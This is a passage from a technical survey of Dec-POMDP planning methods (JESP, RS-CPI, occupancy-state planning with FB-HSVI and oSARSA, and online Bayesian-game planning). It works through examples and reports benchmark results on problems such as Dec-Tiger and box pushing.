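maxₐ Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a, m)

where Q(s, a, m) is an upper bound on what the team can earn from state s if it starts with joint action a. The maximum is outside the sum, so the agents must choose the same action for every state they consider possible. In the look-or-wait problem after waiting, an immediate reveal would make the doors worth 10. With the delay, each door is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · (−10) = 0, which is correct.

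The best interval between reveals depends on the problem. On the rovers at 100 steps, a reveal every five steps gives a bound of 276.54, every three steps 273.37, and every six steps 269.24. At some points in this problem, revealing the state adds little to what the agents already know, and reveals every three or six steps happen to fall at those points. Koops later added a version that, for each joint history, places each reveal at whichever of two adjacent steps gives the lower estimate.

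On Dec-Tiger, the method's bound is far too loose. A team that knows where the tiger is can collect 20 without listening, and when the tiger's location is revealed every five steps, the 100-step bound is 436.73. RS-MAA*, which can handle this problem's beliefs, gives 206.44.

### Certifying a single answer

On box pushing, PF-MAA* finds a policy with a value of 2,433.5, and TR-MAA* gives an upper bound of 2,453.4 on the optimal value. The policy is therefore within 19.9 of the optimum and achieves at least 99% of it. Q_MDP's upper bound of 2,628.1 would only guarantee that the policy is within 195 of the optimum.

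PF-MAA* and TR-MAA* do not guarantee any particular gap in advance. They produce a policy's value and an upper bound on the optimal value, and if the two are close, the policy is certified as near-optimal for that problem and horizon. This is consistent with the NEXP-completeness of finding an ε-optimal joint policy, which concerns what an algorithm can guarantee for every Dec-POMDP. On another problem the two values may be far apart, and the hardness result implies that any fast method of this kind must leave a gap on some problems.

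The tiling problems behind the hardness proof show how an upper bound can stay above the true optimum. On the 4 × 4 board with no valid tiling, two agents can still pass every check if they share what they have seen. A bound that lets them pool their observations before answering is therefore 0, while the true optimum is below 0, and finding better policies cannot close that gap.

The policy's value sometimes equals the upper bound. For three-house firefighting at horizon 100, both are −7.176, so the policy is optimal to the precision reported. Fires stop affecting the reward once the team has put them all out, which makes this easier. On the small grid, TR-MAA* was the first planner to establish the exact value for seven steps, 4.474.

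A good policy also makes the proof easier to complete, because A* can use it to discard entries from the start. Koops and colleagues found that supplying a near-optimal policy in advance could halve the running time of TR-MAA* and RS-MAA* and cut their peak memory use to a quarter.

For the small grid at 50 steps, the results show only that the optimal value is between 40.49 and 47.21. GA-FSC's policy might be nearly optimal and the upper bound loose, or there might be a policy 16% better that no planner has found.

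## Why can a team get stuck below its best joint policy?

Dynamic programming and top-down search both build a joint policy from smaller pieces. Local search instead starts with a complete joint policy, often a random one, and improves it one agent at a time. It is heuristic search only in the weaker sense, because it uses no admissible estimate and does not guarantee a team-optimal policy. It can stop at a joint policy that no agent can improve alone, even though the team could do much better by changing several agents' policies together.

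### JESP

The classic method of this kind is Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP), which Nair and colleagues introduced in the same paper as Dec-Tiger. It works as follows:

1. Give every agent a random policy.
2. Pick one agent and hold the other agents' policies fixed.
3. Compute that agent's best response, the policy that earns the team the most given what the others do. Adopt it if it raises the team's value.
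4. Move on to the next agent, and stop when nobody can improve.

With n agents, JESP can stop after n − 1 failed attempts in a row to improve the joint policy, because the agent that changed last is already using a best response. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* traces the idea to a 2002 method by Chadès, Scherrer and Charpillet for agents without memory, and gives the procedure's more general names, alternating maximization and coordinate ascent. A hiker who can walk only north–south or east–west climbs in the same way, and can get stuck on a ridge that rises diagonally.

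The method works well on three-step Dec-Tiger. Suppose both agents start with the policy of always listening, which is worth −6. If agent 2 keeps this policy, agent 1's best response is to listen twice and then open the opposite door if both sounds came from the same side. This raises the value to −0.28. Agent 2's best response is now to do the same, which raises the value to 5.19. Neither agent can improve further, and this joint policy is team-optimal.

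### Computing a best response

Nair and colleagues describe two versions of JESP. One, Exhaustive-JESP, tries every policy the chosen agent could follow. In three-step Dec-Tiger, it checks 2,187 policies per best response, while brute force checks 4.8 million joint policies.

DP-JESP uses the fact that an agent whose partners have fixed policies faces an ordinary single-agent POMDP. The hidden state of this POMDP combines the original state with the partners' observation histories. If both Dec-Tiger agents listen once and agent 1 hears "right", its belief is:

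| Tiger | Partner heard "left" | Partner heard "right" |
|---|---|---|
| On the left | 0.1275 | 0.0225 |
| On the right | 0.1275 | 0.7225 |

The planner generates every belief the agent could reach, then works backwards from the last step, choosing the best action for each belief. It can treat the agent's histories separately because the partner's policy is fixed. This reduces the growth in computation with the horizon from doubly exponential to exponential. At horizon seven, the planner considers about 56,000 sequences of actions and observations, while Exhaustive-JESP would have to try about 4 × 10⁶⁰ policies.

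On a 2 GHz computer, the running times for Dec-Tiger were:

| Horizon | Exhaustive-JESP | DP-JESP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 s | under 0.01 s |
| 3 | 318 s | under 0.01 s |
| 4 | Could not run | 0.02 s |
| 5 | Could not run | 0.11 s |
| 6 | Could not run | 1.4 s |
| 7 | Could not run | 30 s |

In a separate comparison at horizon three, Nair and colleagues counted about 7,000 policy evaluations for Exhaustive-JESP, enough for roughly three best responses, and about four million for brute force. They tried three random starting policies. They report that JESP found the global optimum at horizons two and three, but they give the three-step optimum as −6, the value of always listening. With the rewards they print, the optimum is 5.19, and an exact best response would already improve on always listening. The −6 may be a mistake or reflect an unreported difference in the setup, so the experiment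 is better evidence about speed than about solution quality.

Later versions replace the observation histories with finite-state controllers. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent one of these controllers. An agent then only needs a belief about the state and its partners' current controller nodes, so the best-response problem stays finite even if the team acts forever. *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (2023) extends this to problems where the planner has only a simulator.

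*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) considers teams that are uncertain only about the starting state, such as robots crossing a forest without knowing which paths are blocked. If the partners' controllers are fixed and deterministic, the starting state and the agent's own actions determine everything that follows. Finding each best response then means solving a deterministic POMDP, for which fast specialized solvers exist. The benchmarks introduced with this method scale to millions of states and thousands of observations per agent, but the method is not guaranteed to find the best joint policy.

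### What the guarantee covers

The proof that JESP stops at a person-by-person optimal joint policy is short. Suppose agent 1 replaces its policy π₁ with a best response π₁′ while agent 2 keeps π₂. Then

V(π₁′, π₂) ≥ V(π₁, π₂)

because π₁ was one of the policies agent 1 could have chosen. The team's value therefore never falls. If agents switch only when the value strictly rises, no joint policy can occur twice. There are finitely many deterministic joint policies, so the process must stop. When it does, each agent's policy is a best response to the others, so the joint policy is person-by-person optimal.

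The proof gives no bound on how long this takes. Nair and colleagues note that, in the worst case, Exhaustive-JESP has the same complexity as searching all joint policies. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) similarly notes that a general convergence theorem for best-response methods does not by itself imply a rate of convergence.

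The proof compares the final joint policy only with alternatives that differ in one agent's policy. *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures* (2026) describes person-by-person optimality as the natural standard for players who can't communicate before play to agree on the best pair of strategies. An offline planner for a Dec-POMDP chooses all the policies itself, so if it stops at a poor equilibrium, the cause is its search method.

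### The 2/6/−10 game

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-step game in which two agents each choose a or b:

| | Agent 2 chooses a | Agent 2 chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses a | 2 | −10 |
| Agent 1 chooses b | −10 | 6 |

Suppose each agent's starting policy is to choose a with probability 0.9. Agent 1 updates first:

- Choosing a is worth 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · (−10) = 0.8.
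- Choosing b is worth 0.9 · (−10) + 0.1 · 6 = −8.4.

Agent 1 therefore switches to always choosing a. Agent 2 now gets 2 from a and −10 from b, so it also always chooses a. The search stops at 2, although the team could earn 6.

If each agent instead starts by choosing a with probability 0.1, agent 1's expected reward is −8.8 for a and 4.4 for b. Agent 1 switches to b, agent 2 follows, and the team earns 6. The outcome depends on whether agent 2 initially chooses a with probability above or below 4/7, where agent 1 is indifferent between a and b.

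The possible loss has no upper limit. If the payoff for both choosing b were a million instead of 6, "both choose a" would still be person-by-person optimal, because an agent that switched alone would still earn −10. A larger payoff makes a good outcome more likely from a random start, but it doesn't help a team that has already settled on a.

Nair and colleagues found this kind of trap in their second version of Dec-Tiger, which has no penalty when both agents open the right-hand door together. Doing so twice, without listening, is worth 20 in total. JESP sometimes stopped at a joint policy worth −4, in which both agents listen twice. If one agent instead opened the door alone at the first step, the team would earn an average of −46 on that step, so neither agent changes its policy on its own.

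### Starting again

Restarting from new random policies solved the problem in that experiment. More generally, the 2021 method with finite-state controllers finds the best joint controller of the chosen size with probability 1, provided it has unlimited random restarts and computes exact best responses. In practice, it uses an approximate solver and rejects any policy that lowers the value, so the search still terminates but may stop before reaching an equilibrium.

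Reaching the optimum can take an enormous number of restarts. Suppose a team plays the 2/6/−10 game ten times and observes nothing useful between rounds. Each agent starts with a random sequence of a and b, and agent 1's best response is to copy agent 2's sequence. The team then earns 6 in each round where that sequence has b and 2 in each round where it has a. The average total is 40, and only one start in 1,024 reaches the optimum of 60. With 100 rounds, about one start in 10³⁰ reaches the optimum.

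Choosing better starting policies can help. The 2021 method derives them from an easier problem in which one central controller sees every observation. The 2025 method computes each agent's first policy as if its partners could see the true state, which avoids planning over joint observations. Neither approach changes the guarantee on the final result.

### Optimism and caution

In April 2026, Sinha and colleagues proposed two changes to the updates themselves. They call the result risk-seeking conservative policy iteration, or RS-CPI.

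The first change makes the planner temporarily optimistic. It replaces the expected reward with

(1/λ) · log E[e^(λX)]

where X is the reward and λ is positive. High rewards count for more in this formula than in an ordinary average, and as λ approaches zero the formula approaches the expected reward. In the bad start of the 2/6/−10 game, with λ = 1, a scores 1.89 and b scores 3.70. Agent 1 therefore switches to b, agent 2 follows, and the team earns 6.

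The formula also overvalues gambles whose bad outcomes come from chance rather than from a partner that could change its policy. RS-CPI therefore reduces λ to zero as it runs, then continues with the ordinary expected reward until it converges.

Optimism can't help once a partner's policy is certain. If agent 2 always chooses a, then b is worth −10 to agent 1 for every λ. The second change, adapted from work by Kakade and Langford in 2002, avoids settling so quickly. Instead of adopting the best response outright, an agent mixes it with its old policy:

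new policy = (1 − α) · old policy + α · best response

With α = 0.1, if an agent chooses a with probability 0.9 and its best response is b, the probability of a drops to 0.81. Actions that look bad early on keep some probability, so the planner can still find them if they work well after a partner changes its policy.

RS-CPI also limits each agent to a fixed number of memory states. At each time step, the agent's policy maps its current memory state and latest observation to an action and a new memory state. With two memory states per agent in Dec-Tiger, the planner tracks only 2 · 2² · 2² = 32 combinations of state, observations and memories at each step, instead of a set of histories that grows exponentially. One pass of updates takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the number of memory states.

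The convergence proof doesn't bound the number of passes. It also guarantees only that, in the limit, no agent can gain by changing its rule for one time step while everything else stays fixed. Full person-by-person optimality is stronger because it also rules out gains from changing an agent's rules for several steps together.

### What the two changes contribute

Sinha and colleagues tested RS-CPI with two memory states per agent, then removed each change in turn. These are the values for 100 steps:

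| Problem | Neither change | Caution only | Optimism only | RS-CPI | Best of two other planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | −200.00 | 91.93 | −200.00 | 120.30 | 170.91 |
| Recycling robots | 308.40 | 308.40 | 308.40 | 308.79 | 308.79 |
| Box pushing | 753.44 | 771.35 | 597.68 | 2,352.18 | 2,433.5 |
| Mars rovers | 178.40 | 178.60 | 249.29 | 252.63 | 249.92 |

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the other planners, PF-MAA* and FB-HSVI, were faster. RS-CPI's results are the best of five random starts, with α and the initial λ tuned separately for each problem. The reduced versions used the settings chosen for the full method, which may exaggerate their losses.

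How much each change helps depends on the problem. On box pushing, neither helps much alone, but together they triple the value. On the rovers, optimism alone gives almost all of the improvement. On recycling robots, even plain best response gets within 0.2% of the best known value, so local optima cause little loss there.

The −200 on Dec-Tiger is exactly what a team gets by listening 100 times. JESP escaped this policy in the three-step example above. Plain best response likely fails here because it updates one time step at a time. To use two sounds, an agent must store the first in memory and later choose an action based on it, and neither change helps without the other. An agent can thus get stuck because its own time steps aren't coordinated, even when its partner isn't the obstacle.

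RS-CPI reaches only 120.30 over 100 steps because it stops at a worse policy than its memory allows. The three-step policy of listening twice and then acting requires storing only one sound, because the other is the latest observation. Repeating it 33 times and listening at the last step is worth about 169.3. Two memory states are enough for this, so RS-CPI fell at least 49 short of the best policy it could have represented. Over nine steps, it matched the value of three repetitions, 15.57.

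### How much memory do the benchmarks need?

The next table gives RS-CPI's values for different numbers of memory states. An agent with one memory state reacts only to the time step and its latest observation.

| Problem | Steps | 1 state | 2 states | 3 states | 4 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 20 | −31.77 | 27.63 | 31.58 | 30.69 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | −123.01 | 120.30 | 145.14 | 152.04 |
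| Box pushing | 100 | 2,228.57 | 2,352.18 | 2,410.70 | 2,421.33 |

More memory usually helps, but on Dec-Tiger with 20 steps, adding a fourth memory state lowers the value found. An agent can ignore a memory state, so the extra one can't lower the best available value, and the drop must come from the search. The search found 31.58 with three states, more than the 28.75 and 29.12 that the two other planners reached. But a team could earn 32.98 by following the optimal 12-step policy and then the optimal eight-step one. Even on this tiny problem, the best value in a comparison table may be below the optimum.

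The more surprising result is how well memoryless agents do on larger problems. On box pushing, they earn about 92% of the best known value. Each agent sees only what is directly in front of it, but together with the time step this is often enough:

1. Both agents see empty space and move forward.
2. Each sees the other and turns to face the large box.
3. Both see the large box and push it together for the large reward.

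The problem then resets and the cycle repeats. If one agent's first move fails, that agent still sees empty space at the second step. It turns, sees a small box at the third step and pushes it for a smaller reward. In the rover problem, each agent sees its location and whether the team has already done an experiment there, so the environment stores what the agent would otherwise have to remember.

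Sinha and colleagues chose their test problems by the number of history-based policies, a common measure of difficulty. At horizon four, a Dec-Tiger agent has about 14 million policies and a box-pushing agent about 8 × 10⁹³. But if a box-pushing agent reacts only to its latest observation and the time step, the number falls to about 4.3 billion. They conclude that the amount of memory agents need should also be a measure of difficulty, and call for benchmarks that require more memory.

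The amount of memory a good policy needs is a useful measure, but it doesn't determine how hard a problem is to solve. In Dec-Tiger, a policy worth 169.3 requires remembering only one sound, yet RS-CPI with two memory states falls far short of that value. Box pushing also needs little memory, but plain best response earns less than a third of the best known value, and exact search becomes difficult at horizon five. If a good policy has a short description, the planner has fewer candidates to consider, but it still has to find that policy, and proving it team-optimal requires showing that no policy with more memory does better.

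## Can a central planner restore dynamic programming with a guarantee?

No agent in a Dec-POMDP can replace its history with a belief about the hidden state, but an offline planner chooses every agent's policy, so it can compute the probability of each combination of hidden state and private histories at every step. *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2016) treats this distribution, called the occupancy state, as the state of a single-agent problem. Ordinary dynamic programming applies to that problem, and an optimal solution to it is team-optimal for the original Dec-POMDP.

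### Planning over occupancy states

At each step t, the planner chooses a joint decision rule βₜ, which gives every agent an action for each history it might have. The occupancy state after the first t rules is

ξₜ(s, θ) = Pr(s, θ | b₀, β₀, …, βₜ₋₁)

where s is a hidden state and θ is a combination of the agents' histories. If the planner now picks rule β, the expected reward for the step is

R(ξ, β) = Σ ξ(s, θ) · R(s, β(θ))

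and the next occupancy state ξ′ has the entries

ξ′(s′, θo) = Σₛ ξ(s, θ) · T(s′ | s, β(θ)) · O(o | β(θ), s′)

where θo is θ extended by the joint observation o. The planner sees nothing while the team acts, so the same ξ and β always lead to the same ξ′. The Bellman equation, which defines the best value from each step onwards, therefore needs no average over possible next states:

V*ₜ(ξ) = max over β of [ R(ξ, β) + V*ₜ₊₁(ξ′) ]

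with V* equal to zero after the last step. Both the reward and the next occupancy state depend on the earlier rules only through ξ. Two partial joint policies that lead to the same occupancy state therefore have the same best continuation, and the planner can forget which of them it chose.

The agents don't need the occupancy state at run time, because each one still acts on its own history.

### One update on Dec-Tiger

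Before the first step there are no histories, so the occupancy state is just the start distribution, with 0.5 for each side. If both agents listen, the team receives −2 and the next occupancy state has eight entries:

| Agent 1 heard, agent 2 heard | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.36125 | 0.01125 |
| Left, right | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| Right, left | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
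| Right, right | 0.01125 | 0.36125 |

The top left entry is 0.5 · 0.85 · 0.85. With one step to go, the planner can use this table to compute the expected reward of any joint decision rule. If each agent opens the door opposite the sound it heard, the expected reward is 0.7225 · 20 + 0.0225 · (−50) + 0.255 · (−100) = −12.175. If one agent does so and the other listens, it is −7.5. It is best for both agents to listen again, at −2, so the two-step total is −4.

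Suppose instead that agent 1 listens at the first step and agent 2 opens the left door. The problem resets and both agents hear random sounds, so all eight entries are 0.125. Neither agent has learned anything, so the planner can merge each agent's two histories, which leaves two entries of 0.5, as at the start.

### Older versions of the idea

Control theorists had this idea much earlier. Sinha and colleagues liken the occupancy-state problem to the *designer's approach*, which they trace to work by Hans Witsenhausen in 1973 and a 2008 thesis by Aditya Mahajan. Before the system runs, the designer chooses all the control rules, one time step at a time, and tracks the probability distribution they produce. The approach also works for agents with a fixed amount of memory, where the distribution covers memory states instead of histories. The resulting dynamic program is exponential in the size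 of the Dec-POMDP.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis generalized this in 2013 with the *common-information approach*, for teams that share part of what they see. They imagine a coordinator that knows only the information all agents share. At each step, it gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule for choosing an action based on the agent's private information. The coordinator's state is a distribution over hidden states and the agents' private information, given the shared information.

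If Dec-Tiger agents learned each other's sounds one step late, for instance, only each agent's latest sound would be private, and the coordinator's state would never need more than eight entries. If the agents shared everything immediately, that state would be an ordinary POMDP belief. In a standard Dec-POMDP the agents share nothing, so the coordinator sees no more than the designer does and has to track the full occupancy state.

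### Why the value function is convex

Rewriting the problem does not make it solvable by itself, because there are infinitely many possible occupancy states. The shape of V* makes up for this to some extent. Suppose the planner has fixed all the remaining decision rules. Each pair of state and joint history (s, θ) then has a definite expected future reward α(s, θ), and the value of the plan is the weighted average

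Σ ξ(s, θ) · α(s, θ)

This is linear in ξ. There are finitely many deterministic plans for the remaining steps, and V* is the pointwise maximum of their linear functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex.

Dec-Tiger with one step left and no observations illustrates the shape of the value function. Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Both agents listening is worth −2, both opening the right door is worth 70p − 50, and both opening the left door is worth 20 − 70p. The maximum of the three is −2 for p between about 0.31 and 0.69, and it rises linearly on either side to 20 at p = 0 and p = 1.

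A planner can use this shape to bound values it has not computed. Any α-vector gives a lower bound everywhere, because the team could follow the corresponding plan from any belief. Convexity gives upper bounds. For example, p = 0.75 lies halfway between 0.5 and 1, where the values are −2 and 20, so its value is at most their average, 9, compared with a true value of 2.5.

The value vectors in the 2004 bottom-up algorithm are also linear, but each is defined for one agent, over its partners' future policy trees. An α-vector is defined for the whole team, over histories whose probabilities depend on the planner's earlier choices.

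### How FB-HSVI closes the gap

Dibangoye and colleagues use both bounds in *feature-based heuristic search value iteration*, or FB-HSVI. This is heuristic search in the exact sense, since an estimate that is never too low guides it. The upper bound starts as the value the team could get if it saw the true state, and the lower bound assumes the worst possible reward at every step. The search then repeats the following:

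1. Begin at the start distribution.
2. Choose the joint decision rule with the highest immediate reward plus upper bound for the next occupancy state. Lower the current upper bound to that total.
3. Move to the next occupancy state and repeat step 2. Stop at the end of the horizon, where the two bounds meet, or where even the upper bound can't beat the best complete policy so far.
4. Go back along the path and add a new α-vector to the lower bound at each occupancy state.

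The search ends when the two bounds at the start differ by at most ε. If it stops sooner, the remaining difference still limits how far its policy is from optimal.

On two-step Dec-Tiger, FB-HSVI starts from the same estimates as MAA* with Q_MDP. Its first pass evaluates listening and gets a total of −4, and its second evaluates both agents opening the left door and gets −17. Both agents opening the right door leads to the same merged occupancy state, so FB-HSVI can rule out that option without exploring it, whereas MAA* has to extend both door-opening policies.

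Dibangoye and colleagues prove that each pass permanently settles at least one occupancy state. Deterministic rules can reach only finitely many occupancy states, so the search must finish. Their upper bound on the number of passes is doubly exponential in the horizon.

### Compression and backups

Without history compression, the method could not solve any benchmark beyond four steps. The four-step recycling robots problem took 697 seconds without compression and 0.3 seconds with it.

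FB-HSVI normally merges histories with a stricter equivalence test than GMAA*-IC's, though it could use that one too. It finds the shortest window of recent actions and observations such that all possible histories sharing the same window are equivalent, and keeps only that window. This merges fewer histories within any one occupancy state, but windows carry over more easily between occupancy states, so the planner can reuse more of its bounds. On recycling robots, it needed 6 joint histories in total, against 38 with the looser test. On six-step Dec-Tiger, it needed 30, against 126.

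Dibangoye and colleagues suspect that Dec-Tiger always has an optimal joint policy based on the last three actions and observations. The optimal five-step policy that Koops and colleagues describe does not fit this pattern, because its last decision depends on four sounds.

Choosing the best rule in step 2 is itself a large problem, since Dec-Tiger has 43 million joint decision rules at its fourth step. In the 2013 conference version of the work, Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues replaced enumeration with a constraint solver, which cut the time for four steps from 9,164 seconds to 2.66. Peralez and colleagues describe backups that instead use mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables, such as those representing whether an agent takes an action after a history, must be whole numbers. Both kinds of solver can avoid listing every rule, but neither avoids the worst case.

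### Results, and some broken guarantees

The 2016 experiments set ε to 0.01. These are the longest horizons reported for each problem:

| Problem | Steps | Value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 66 s |
| Small grid | 10 | 6.03 | 581 s |
| 3 × 3 grid | 30 | 24.33 | 457 s |
| Box pushing | 10 | 223.74 | 294 s |
| Mars rovers | 10 | 26.31 | 63 s |
| Recycling robots | 100 | 308.78 | 3 s |
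| Broadcast channel | 100 | 90.76 | 473 s |

No earlier exact planner in the comparison solved as long a horizon on any of these problems. The channel result also shows how much value MBDP loses on that problem, where its 100-step policy was worth 90.29.

Later papers give FB-HSVI values for longer horizons, and several are well below policies that other planners have found since:

| Problem | Steps | FB-HSVI | Better value found since |
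|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 10 | 223.74 | 224.28 |
| Box pushing | 20 | 458.10 | 474.97 |
| Box pushing | 40 | 636.28 | 941.07 |
| Dec-Tiger | 20 | 28.75 | 31.58 |
| Small grid | 40 | 28.55 | 30.93 |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 249.92 | 255.18 |

None of these FB-HSVI policies is within 0.01 of the optimum. For the longer horizons, this is probably because the search stopped before its bounds met. The 40-step box-pushing search looks especially incomplete, because FB-HSVI's 50-step value is 1,134.70 and good policies earn only about 245 in ten steps.

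The ten-step box-pushing result is harder to explain, because the 2016 paper lists it as solved. The 2013 version listed 220.45 for the same problem, also with an ε of 0.01, so that figure was off by at least 3.8. The error may lie in the software or the compression rather than the theorem, but an ε reported for this method needs checking against other planners' values.

### One agent at a time

Peralez and colleagues keep the central planner but have it choose one agent's decision rule at a time. After each choice, the planner updates its occupancy state to record which action that agent will take after each history. With n agents, a horizon of h steps becomes n · h planning steps, though the agents still act simultaneously.

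In return, each choice is much easier, because once the planner fixes an α-vector for what follows, the best action after one of the agent's histories no longer depends on the agent's actions after the others. At the fourth step of Dec-Tiger, an agent has eight histories and three actions, so the planner makes 24 comparisons per vector instead of considering 6,561 rules. It repeats this for every stored α-vector and keeps the best result. The backup takes time polynomial in the number of vectors and the size of the occupancy state, whereas a simultaneous backup can take doubly exponential time.

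The planner needs several vectors to avoid the kind of local optimum where JESP can get stuck. In the 2/6/−10 game, suppose the planner chooses for agent 1 first. Under the vector for "agent 2 will choose a", agent 1's best choice is a, with value 2. Under the vector for "agent 2 will choose b", its best choice is b, with value 6. The planner finds the optimum if it has both vectors, but gets only 2 if it has just the vector for a.

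### Where the hardness goes

Polynomial backups are consistent with the NEXP-completeness result because the quantities they depend on can be enormous. If Dec-Tiger agents keep listening, the occupancy state has 2 · 4ᵗ entries after t steps, or about 2.1 million after ten. In box pushing, it can have 39 million entries after four steps.

The number of vectors can grow even faster. To guarantee the best choice for agent 1 at the last step of four-step Dec-Tiger, the planner may need a vector for each of agent 2's 6,561 rules. This takes about 157,000 comparisons, far fewer than 43 million, but the number of rules is still doubly exponential in the horizon. Unless EXP equals NEXP, exponentially many backups won't always be enough to find an ε-optimal policy.

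Compression helps when histories can be merged. After ten rounds of listening in Dec-Tiger, merging them reduces the 2.1 million entries to 2 · 11 · 11 = 242.

### Experiments with two to seven agents

Peralez and colleagues tested their idea with oSARSA, a reinforcement-learning method that plans over occupancy states. It tries mostly the decision rules that look best, and sometimes accepts a worse policy to escape a local optimum. It stores only one α-vector per planning step, so it depends on this exploration to avoid traps like the one above. It is guaranteed to find an ε-optimal policy eventually, but it keeps no upper bound, so when it stops after an hour, there is no way to tell from the run how close its policy is to optimal.

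The table gives the best of three runs for 100 steps, with a limit of one hour on one processor core:

| Problem | Sequential oSARSA | Simultaneous oSARSA | FB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 170.91 | 169.30 | 170.90 |
| Small grid | 78.37 | 78.31 | 75.92 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 94.35 | Out of time | 94.24 |
| Box pushing | 2,366.21 | 1,895.16 | Not available |
| Mars rovers | 255.18 | Out of time | 249.92 |

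The rover policy is the best reported for 100 steps. Its value is at least 96% of the optimum, given the upper bound of 265.73 from Koops and colleagues. PF-MAA* does better on box pushing, with a value of 2,433.5.

The advantage of sequential planning is clearer with larger teams. Peralez and colleagues compared it with two standard learning methods in which each agent learns separately:

| Problem (10 steps) | Agents | Sequential oSARSA | Simultaneous oSARSA | Better of the separate learners |
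|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3 | 11.29 | Out of time | −9.82 |
| Tiger | 5 | 2.41 | Out of time | −126.62 |
| Recycling robots | 5 | 133.84 | 133.84 | 74.50 |
| Recycling robots | 7 | 185.50 | Out of time | 91.07 |
| Small grid | 4 | 4.09 | Out of time | 1.84 |

With seven recycling robots, the simultaneous version ran out of time even for two steps. If each robot has three actions and two observations, as in the two-robot version, the second step has 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, joint decision rules.

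Some of these policies are not close to optimal. On Tiger with five agents, sequential oSARSA earned 3.84 over four steps but −5.43 over eight. If this version has the same resets and left–right symmetry as the original, the agents could earn at least 7.68 over eight steps by following the four-step policy, then discarding their observations and following either the same policy or its mirror image. The search would then have fallen at least 13 points short of optimal at eight steps, although the theory behind it is exact.

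The faster backup also helps less with certification than with finding policies, because it relies on value functions made of α-vectors, which give lower bounds. Peralez and colleagues note that methods like FB-HSVI, which also need upper bounds, may not benefit fully.

### Extensions to games

Recent work has extended occupancy states to two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025), the planner's Bellman equation takes a maximum over one player's decision rules and a minimum over the other's. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) splits each step of the game into two planning steps, one per player, and proves that this leaves the optimal value unchanged.

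In leader–follower games, the players have separate rewards, so a single running total is not enough. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) still uses a deterministic occupancy state, but defines a separate measure of the reward each player has collected so far.

The size of the planning problem remains an obstacle in games too. According to *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026), the central planner has the correct value equation but faces a very large decision space, and existing point-based methods give little guidance on which occupancy states to sample.

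## What happens when agents look ahead while acting?

An offline planner has to prepare a response to every history the team might experience, while an online planner computes only the next action from what has happened so far and repeats this at every step. Online planning is heuristic search in the weaker sense, because the planner looks a step or so ahead, estimates the rest, and does not guarantee a team-optimal joint policy. This is straightforward for a single POMDP agent, which can update its belief and choose the best action for that belief, but in a team each agent has a different history to plan from.

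### How two sensible agents clash

Suppose both Dec-Tiger agents have listened once and one step remains. Agent 1 heard "left", so it is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. If each agent picks the best joint action for its own belief, agent 1 expects 0.85 · 20 + 0.15 · (−50) = 9.5 from both agents opening the right door and −2 from both listening, so it opens the right door. Agent 2 heard "right", so the same calculation leads it to open the left door, and the team gets −100.

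Each agent expects a reward of 9.5, but the agents hear different sounds 25.5% of the time, which lowers the team's expected reward to −12.175, so the team would do better by listening.

Roth (2007), in *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*, calculates the effect over an endless run of the game, with a hearing accuracy of 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that has heard "left" twice is 84.5% sure of the tiger's position and wants to open the right door. Whether it should do so depends on its partner:

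| Partner's action | Open the right door | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | 8.33 | 20.13 (listen) |
| Open left | −83.62 | −22.70 (open left) |

When the agents' actions clash, their later decisions also suffer. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the listener still counts the sounds it heard before the reset as evidence.

### Acting only on shared information

In Roth's remedy, agents ignore their private observations until they have broadcast them. All agents start from the same belief and build the same tree of possible joint histories. They then choose the joint action with the highest average value over the tree, estimating later rewards as if they will share everything from the next step on. Because they all do the same calculation and break ties in the same way, they always choose the same joint action.

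After one round of listening, the tree contains four joint histories. The average value over these histories is 29.20 for listening again, 10.08 for opening the same door, and −74.92 for opening different doors, so the agents listen again. The method guarantees that the agents won't clash, but it doesn't guarantee that they will achieve anything. Without messages, they would keep listening forever because the shared information never favours either side.

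Messages let agents use their private observations to choose joint actions. Before each action, an agent removes from its copy of the tree every joint history that contradicts its own observations. If this changes the best joint action, and the gain exceeds the penalty for a message, the agent broadcasts its observations.

This rule can keep agents from communicating when they should. If both hear "left" at the first step, their combined evidence is enough for a centralized team to open the right door. But neither agent's observation alone would change the joint action, so neither sends a message. Roth acknowledges that agents may undervalue communication because they don't consider the combined effect of several messages.

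### One Bayesian game per step

Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs*, let agents act on private observations without exchanging messages. The agents carry out the forward sweep while acting, by each solving the same one-step Bayesian game at every step, with an estimate such as Q_MDP for later rewards. Each agent then looks up the action for its actual history.

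Because the game includes possible clashes, the agents listen again after each has heard one sound. After each has heard two sounds, with one step left, solving the game yields the last step of the optimal three-step policy, whereas agents that used only shared information would still be listening.

The resulting policies are locally optimal with respect to the chosen estimate, but this does not bound how far they can be from the team optimum. The 2004 experiments included a simple problem for which the full game could also be constructed, and larger problems inspired by robotics.

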